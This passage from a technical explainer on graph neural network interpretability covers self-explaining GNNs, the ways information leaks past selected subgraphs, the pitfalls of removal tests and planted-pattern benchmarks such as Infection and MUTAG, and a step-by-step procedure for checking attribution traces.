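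Across five architectures and four datasets, EXPASS raised the area under the ROC curve by 1.5% on average and improved a faithfulness score by 39.7%. That score compares the prediction for the full graph with the prediction from only the highest-ranked features. EXPASS trains the network on graphs that keep only the top 40% of edges or features, so the network has already been trained on the kind of input used in the test. The improvement may partly reflect this training, and it doesn't show that the explanations include everything that determined their scores.

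### Closing the leaks

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues identify four ways for outside information to get in besides the choice of subgraph, each with a possible remedy.

The classifier may receive the detector's embeddings instead of the original features. In the example, A's embedding of 12 already contains D's 5, so selecting A alone would also pass on D's information. Giving the classifier the original features avoids this.

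Small nonzero weights also let messages through from outside the explanation, and setting them to exactly zero stops this. A readout that sums all the nodes lets in outside information too, so it should include only the selected ones. For example, if the detector keeps only A–B, the final values are 6, 6, 0 and 5, and D still contributes 5 of the total of 17. Virtual nodes and other non-local connections mix the explanation with the rest of the graph, so the classifier should not use them.

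These changes were tested on several networks, using a faithfulness score from 0 to 100 that combines the explanation's sufficiency and necessity. RAGE is another self-explaining network, and CIGA and LECI are related designs meant to work on new kinds of data. Motif2 and Motif-Size are synthetic datasets, BBBP contains molecules, and CMNIST contains coloured digits.

| Change | Network and dataset | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
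| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original features | CIGA, Motif2 | 38 to 49 | 46% to 53% |
| Original features | CIGA, CMNIST | 36 to 49 | 23% to 13% |
| Exact zeros | RAGE, BBBP | 33 to 46 | 82% to 84% |
| Exact zeros | GSAT, Motif2 | 61 to 24 | 92% to 53% |
| Readout of selected nodes | GSAT, Motif-Size | 60 to 65 | 90% to 90% |
| No non-local connections | LECI, CMNIST | 48 to 57 | 26% to 46% |
| No non-local connections | GSAT, CMNIST | 48 to 46 | 25% to 27% |

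Restricting the readout was the safest change. On the datasets where a small subgraph could plausibly be enough, it improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in 4. Setting weights to exactly zero worked well for RAGE but ruined GSAT's training on Motif2, probably because gradient descent works poorly with such weights.

All four changes together still wouldn't stop the code in the example, where the choice between A–B and A–C depends on D. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the detector less sensitive to irrelevant changes. One could go further and compute each edge's score only from the original features of its two nodes. The score of A–B would then depend only on 1 and 2, so D couldn't affect it. But the detector could no longer recognise that an edge belongs to a ring or a nitro group, which is often the reason for using a GNN.

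The dependence on the neighbourhood also makes explanations unstable. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran self-explaining networks a second time on their own explanations and got different edge scores. If the first explanation in the example leaves out B–D, A's embedding changes from 12 to 7 in the second run, and any score based on it can change.

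On datasets with known answers, the scores of the correct edges mostly stayed the same, while those of some irrelevant edges moved a lot. Tai and colleagues therefore lower the score of each edge in proportion to how much it changed:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big).$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the edge's scores in the two runs, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.4, so it now ranks below an edge that stays at 0.7 and keeps its score.

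This improved the AUC for finding the correct edges in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets. The largest gain was from 83.5% to 87.4%, and the correction added only 4% to 6% to the running time. However, the correction doesn't detect codes. If we run the detector for red and blue nodes on the green node alone, it selects the green node again, because there are no blue nodes to outnumber the red ones, so the explanation is stable even though it is useless.

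A stronger size penalty can backfire. When Tai and colleagues increased it for SMGNN on a synthetic dataset, the scores of the correct edges began to depend on their surroundings too, and accuracy fell from about 96% to 81%. The same group had earlier found that a weak penalty lets irrelevant edges into the explanation. The penalty has to be strong enough to exclude those edges, but not so strong that the network has to compress its evidence into a code.

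For some tasks, no small subgraph contains all the evidence, as with the coloured edges in the GraphMask test and the red and blue nodes here. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the smallest subgraph sufficient for a prediction can have a faithfulness of zero, because a faithful explanation must include every cause. It proposes a network with a second channel that applies a simple, readable rule to the features, such as "more blue than red", instead of selecting a subgraph.

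Other self-explaining networks compare each graph with prototypes, which are typical patterns they learn for each class. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested two of these networks, ProtGNN and PGIB, by masking the prototypes with the highest weights. The predictions hardly changed, so the prototypes didn't explain well how the networks recognised a class.

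Their own network, GraphOracle, learns how strongly each class depends on a set of subgraphs taken from the data, and masking the top subgraphs changed its predictions much more. But GraphOracle matches a graph to a subgraph by the distance between their embeddings, so a graph can score highly on a subgraph it doesn't contain. A high score therefore doesn't identify which of the graph's nodes or edges led to the prediction.

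## How can one tell whether a trace is right?

Most tests of an attribution take one of two forms. A removal test deletes the highest-scoring parts of the graph, or keeps only those parts, and runs the model again. A ground-truth test uses graphs with a planted pattern that determines the label, and checks whether the attribution highlights that pattern. Either test can reject a correct attribution or accept a wrong one.

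### Removal tests and unfamiliar graphs

Removing edges can produce a graph unlike anything in the training data. Suppose A has exactly two neighbours in every training graph. One network adds up the neighbours' numbers and another doubles their average, so they agree on every training graph. If the neighbours' numbers are 2 and 0, both networks output 2. If we delete the edge to the neighbour with 0, the sum is still 2, but the doubled average rises to 4. The edge therefore scores 0 in the first network and −2 in the second.

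Keeping only a small explanation usually changes the graph even more than removing it. If a model adds up the embeddings of all 30 atoms in a molecule, keeping only three atoms shrinks the total to perhaps a tenth of its usual size. The predicted class may change for that reason alone, even if those three atoms contained all the evidence.

One correction is to retrain the model, which *Zorro* lists among the three dominant ways to test explanations. We delete the top-ranked edges from every graph, train a new model on what is left and see how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on reduced graphs, they aren't unusual inputs for it. *GInX-Eval* (2023) fine-tunes the existing model instead. It also compares each method with three reference rankings: a random one, the correct one and the correct one reversed. These references check the test itself, since a useful test should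 put the correct ranking near the top and its reverse near the bottom.

But retraining measures what information the data contain, which may differ from what the original model used. If a molecule has two nitro groups and we delete one, the new model can learn from the other. Deleting an informative edge can lower the new model's accuracy even if the original model ignored that edge.

We can also replace inputs instead of removing them. RDT-Fidelity, which *BAGEL* (2022) uses, keeps the features in the explanation, gives all the others random values, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. In the running example, the edges are A–B, A–C and B–D, the features are A = 1, B = 2, C = 0 and D = 5, and the output at A is 12. Suppose the class is positive when the output is above 10, and we draw each random value from 0, 1, 2 and 5. Keeping the features of B and D preserves the class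 in 15 of 16 cases, while keeping those of A and C preserves it in only 5. The edges stay in place, so every message keeps its usual factor. But the test covers only features, and random values can form combinations that never occur in real data.

A simpler safeguard is to compare each removal with a random removal of the same size, as Nerini and colleagues did. Both resulting graphs are unusual, though not necessarily to the same degree.

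None of this helps if the explanation is a code like those described in the previous section, where the selected nodes signal the answer without being evidence for it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues found that such explanations can pass most existing faithfulness tests. Someone could even plant a code to hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute. The researchers' own test, described in the previous section, caught the planted codes too.

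### When either of two motifs is enough

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised another objection to removal tests in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises it with a model that detects motif A or motif B. If a graph contains both, removing either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so each motif looks unimportant.

The running example has this property with the threshold of 1.5 from the section on masks, since A–B and A–C are then tiny motifs that each suffice for a positive prediction. The table uses the coarser versions of Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, which are 1 if the class changes and 0 if it doesn't:

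| Explanation | Output without it | Output with only it | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity- (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A–C | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B and A–C | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| B–D | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A–B has a perfect Fidelity- and the worst possible Fidelity+. Both scores are correct, because the edge is sufficient but not necessary.

Combining the measures can hide this. GraphFramEx, a benchmark that Amara and colleagues published in 2022, uses a characterisation score, which is a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity-. With equal weights, it is

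$$C = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Fidelity+}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Fidelity-}}}.$$

A harmonic mean is zero if either of its terms is zero. A–B therefore gets 0, the same as B–D, which is neither sufficient nor necessary. Only the two motifs together get 1. Reporting both measures and also removing edges in pairs is safer. A graph with 30 edges has 435 pairs, so testing them all is feasible, although removing pairs would miss evidence that occurs three times.

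### Does the model use the planted pattern?

Faber and colleagues recommended planted patterns because of these problems with removal. Tortorella (2025) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a dataset with annotated explanations. The explainer gives each node or edge a score, and a threshold turns the scores into a subgraph to compare with the annotation. The comparison is fair only if the trained model relies on the annotated pattern, and Faber and colleagues identified several reasons it might not.

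A model can treat one class as the default. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) builds a GNN whose steps are decision trees, so a person can read the rule it has learned. One such network was trained on BA-2Motifs, where every graph contains either a five-node house or a five-node ring. It learned to predict "house" if it found at least five house nodes and "ring" otherwise, which classified every graph correctly without detecting rings. A test that expects the ring to be highlighted would therefore penalize an explainer that represented this network faithfully.

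Redundant evidence causes a similar problem, because part of a pattern may be enough to identify it. A house is a square with a triangle on top, and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node, the square or the triangle led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. In Tree-Cycles, the planted patterns are six-node rings attached to a binary tree. Apart from the root, only ring nodes have exactly two neighbours, and Müller and colleagues' network used this to recognise them. It decided after two layers, when a ring node's receptive field contains only five of the ring's six nodes, so the full ring can't be the correct explanation of that decision.

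One unusual architecture learned these rules, and a GCN or GIN might learn others. But the examples show that even when a model is perfectly accurate, we can't tell from its accuracy which rule it uses.

A trivial method that doesn't use the model can also score well. If the pattern surrounds the target node, highlighting the nearest nodes can find much of it. So can personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walker from the target visits them. Amara and colleagues later found that simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the early synthetic datasets.

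The problem may be in the model itself. A badly trained model may not have learned the pattern, and no explainer can find evidence the model didn't use. Some architectures also force a model to process parts of the graph outside the pattern.

With real data, the annotation may be wrong. Many papers treat nitro groups as the correct explanation for mutagenic molecules in MUTAG, but according to Müller and colleagues, every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so its presence can't separate the classes. A simple rule based on counting each atom's neighbours is 89% accurate. Part of the confusion comes from papers that use the larger Mutagenicity dataset but call it MUTAG.

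There is some evidence that the two kinds of test agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations by necessity and sufficiency on three datasets with known answers, and the scores correlated strongly with accuracy against those answers. However, one dataset was Tree-Cycles, where the planted answer can contain more than the model needs, so agreement with that answer is weak support.

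A better use of planted patterns is to change what the model learns and see whether the explanation changes too. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, 2023) did this with MixMotif, a set of 3,000 graphs that each join a motif to a base graph. The type of base graph is unrelated to the motif in the clean version but correlated with it in the biased versions, so a model trained on a biased version can learn to use the base graph as a shortcut. PGExplainer gave similar explanations for the clean and biased models, still highlighting the motifs. Those explanations would have scored well on an ordinary ground-truth test, but they didn't expose the bias.

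### The Infection benchmark

Faber and colleagues proposed three benchmarks designed to avoid these pitfalls: Infection, Community and Negative Evidence. Their released code repeats each experiment ten times, using four-layer networks for Infection and Community and a one-layer network for Negative Evidence.

To build an Infection graph, we join nodes at random and mark a small share of them as infected. As in the GAtt tests, the network predicts each node's distance from the nearest infected one, and the path between them is the correct explanation. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.InfectionDataset* generates such graphs together with the correct edges for each prediction. Its sample settings are 500 nodes, 50 infected nodes and a maximum path length of 3. Each pair of nodes is joined with probability 0.004, so each node has about two neighbours. According to the documentation,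 the task comes from an earlier paper, *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*.

If only D is infected in the running example, A's distance is 2 and the correct explanation is D → B → A. Both edges are necessary, since deleting either one separates A from D. The edge between A and C is as close to A as the edge between A and B, but it isn't part of the explanation, so a method that highlights the nearest edges will do badly.

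The evidence is still redundant when two paths tie for shortest, because either is enough to determine the node's class. A node beyond the maximum distance has no path to highlight, so a model can treat its class as the default, as it can with the ring in BA-2Motifs.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. Shin and colleagues measured the AUC for finding the correct edges in three-layer GATs on both Infection and BA-Shapes, the planted houses from the GNNExplainer tests:

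| Method | BA-Shapes | Infection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| GAtt | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.95 |

FastDnX, which explains a simpler model trained to imitate the GNN, came first on BA-Shapes and last of these four on Infection. With GATv2, its AUC was 0.99 on BA-Shapes and 0.51 on Infection, which is no better than chance.

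### Larger benchmarks

Faber and colleagues found that no method did well on all three of their benchmarks, and no method has consistently done best in larger comparisons either. Agarwal and colleagues followed Faber and colleagues' advice in GraphXAI (2023), which includes ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs with known explanations. SubgraphX, the Shapley-based subgraph search, did best on the generated graphs, but gradient methods did best on three real datasets that the researchers had modified so that each label had a single explanation.

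GraphFramEx (2022) instead measured how predictions changed on ten real datasets without known explanations. The plain gradient did best overall. Amara and colleagues turned their results into a decision tree that recommends a method for each purpose. But when they tried it on a new dataset, the best method was one the tree never recommended.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* recounts these results and adds others that conflict. One comparison found SubgraphX consistently better than the other methods, while a study of malware found gradients better. Another found that the best method depended on both the dataset and the GNN's architecture. The comparisons used different models, data and measures, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But the fact that a method came first in one of them is little reason to trust it on a new model. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a newer benchmark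 that uses real molecules, still warns that explanations from any method can be unreliable or misleading.

### Training on the explanations

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a test that needs no annotated answers. They reason that whatever determines a label should still predict it when the rest of the data changes. If an explainer has found the cause, a new network that learns to rely on it should therefore do better on unfamiliar graphs.

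They divide each dataset into four groups by some property, such as molecular weight, and train a GNN on one group. The explainer then marks the top 30% of nodes in each graph. From these, they take the connected subgraph that occurs most often and mark it wherever it appears in the positive examples. Finally, they train a new network with a penalty for depending on unmarked nodes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c + \lambda \sum_v \Big(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c\Big)^2.$$

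The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. In the second term, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to node $v$'s input, $a_v$ is 1 for unmarked nodes and 0 for marked ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by which this network beats an ordinary one on the other groups:

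$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%.$$

Accuracy here is the average over the two classes. If guidance raises it from 80% to 84%, the EGS is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues used two synthetic and two molecular datasets. The synthetic ones, Triangle and Pentagon, contain 750 graphs each. Half of the graphs contain the planted shape, and in the other half every copy of the shape is missing one edge. Fluoride Carbonyl (FC) has 1,946 molecules, and their version of MUTAG has 4,592, so it is different from the 188-molecule version. They removed molecules whose label didn't match whether the known cause was present. They trained 11,200 models across four architectures and eight explainers, with repeated training runs.

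They first checked the premise by using the correct explanations as guidance. These are the EGS results in percent for GATs, with the groups ordered from the lowest to the highest value of the property:

| Dataset | Property | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle | Number of planted shapes | 3.59 | 3.41 | 3.06 | 10.58 |
| Pentagon | Number of planted shapes | 1.42 | 3.35 | 4.55 | 7.76 |
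| FC | Molecular weight | 0.49 | 0.70 | 3.27 | 5.04 |
| MUTAG | Molecular weight | 10.35 | 5.95 | 2.73 | 7.22 |

Every score is positive, but each is the best of three comparisons with the other groups. If guidance had no effect and the three differences were independent, the best of them would still be positive seven times out of eight. The larger gains are harder to explain this way, but gains below 1% mean little.

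The explainers did worse than the correct explanations. On MUTAG, most of them improved accuracy somewhat, but gradient times input lowered it in two of the four groups. On Triangle, many scored exactly zero because the most common subgraph was often a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so the test marked every node and the penalty disappeared. Those zeros aren't evidence for or against the explainers. A negative score isn't conclusive either, because even the correct explanations lowered accuracy for GINs on two groups of FC.

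EGS also doesn't measure whether an explanation is right about the model. Suppose the original network relies on a shortcut, such as a solvent that happens to accompany most mutagenic molecules in the training data. A faithful explanation would highlight the shortcut and get a low EGS, while an explainer that ignored the network and highlighted the real cause would get a high one. The score makes sense for Zhang and colleagues, who want to find the real causes of chemical properties. But because it reduces each explainer's output to one common subgraph, it doesn't test the trace of any single prediction.

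### Matching the test to the unit

Influence is a derivative, so we can check it by changing an input slightly. In the running example, B has an influence of 2 on A's output, so raising B's feature from 2 to 2.01 should raise the output from 12 to 12.02. If it doesn't, the change may have switched a ReLU on or off, and a smaller change is worth trying. Deleting B would be the wrong test because influence doesn't predict the effect of a large change.

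If walk scores are meant to divide the output, the first check is to add them up. The eight walks in the example should total 12. This check catches many coding errors and any bias term that the method has left out, but giving every walk 1.5 would also pass. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that people using attributions that satisfy conservation and a linearity condition can't, in general, do better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying features that a model wrongly relies on. Walk scores therefore also need tests that alter the graph or the model, such as node flipping and parameter randomisation.

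When a method scores message flows by removal, the natural check is to block layer edges, the smallest units that Gui and colleagues could remove. In a linear network, the drop in the output should equal the total score of the flows through the blocked layer edge. For example, blocking B → A in layer 2 lowers A's output by 8, which matches the sum of FlowX's sampled scores for ABA, BBA and DBA (1.625, 2.25 and 4.125). But blocking D → B in layer 1 cuts only DBA and lowers the output by 5, not 4.125. We therefore need to test layer edges in every layer, since the totals for the last layer can be right even when the individual scores are wrong. In a nonlinear network, a mismatch may also come from interactions between flows, so it warrants a closer look but doesn't prove an error. Data with known flows, such as BA-Traffic, can help if the network uses those flows.

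A mask is meant to pick out a small part of the graph that is enough for the prediction, so Fidelity- is the appropriate measure, after rounding the mask's weights to 0 or 1. A good mask would score poorly on Fidelity+ whenever the graph contains a second copy of the evidence. Edge scores should be tested with the kind of removal they describe, either deleting the edge or silencing its message.

### A procedure for checking a trace

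1. Choose one output number, one unit and one kind of removal. For a classifier, the difference between the two highest class scores is often better than a probability, which hardly changes when the model is very confident.
2. Check the model's accuracy on new graphs. If it is poor, don't use a planted pattern to judge the trace.
3. Run the tracing code on a small linear network whose scores you can work out by hand. Confirm that features outside the receptive field score zero.
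4. On the real predictions, run the test that suits the unit.
5. Repeat the test with a random ranking and with one that simply favours edges near the target, keeping the same explanation size. If either does as well, the trace has added nothing.
6. Remove the top-scoring parts one at a time and then in pairs. If a pair has a much larger effect than its members do separately, report them together.
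7. Rerun the method with another random seed, which should barely change the scores. Then randomise the network's last layer, which should change them a lot.
8. Before drawing a conclusion about chemistry or any other subject outside the model, test it on new data in which the suspected cause varies independently of everything else.
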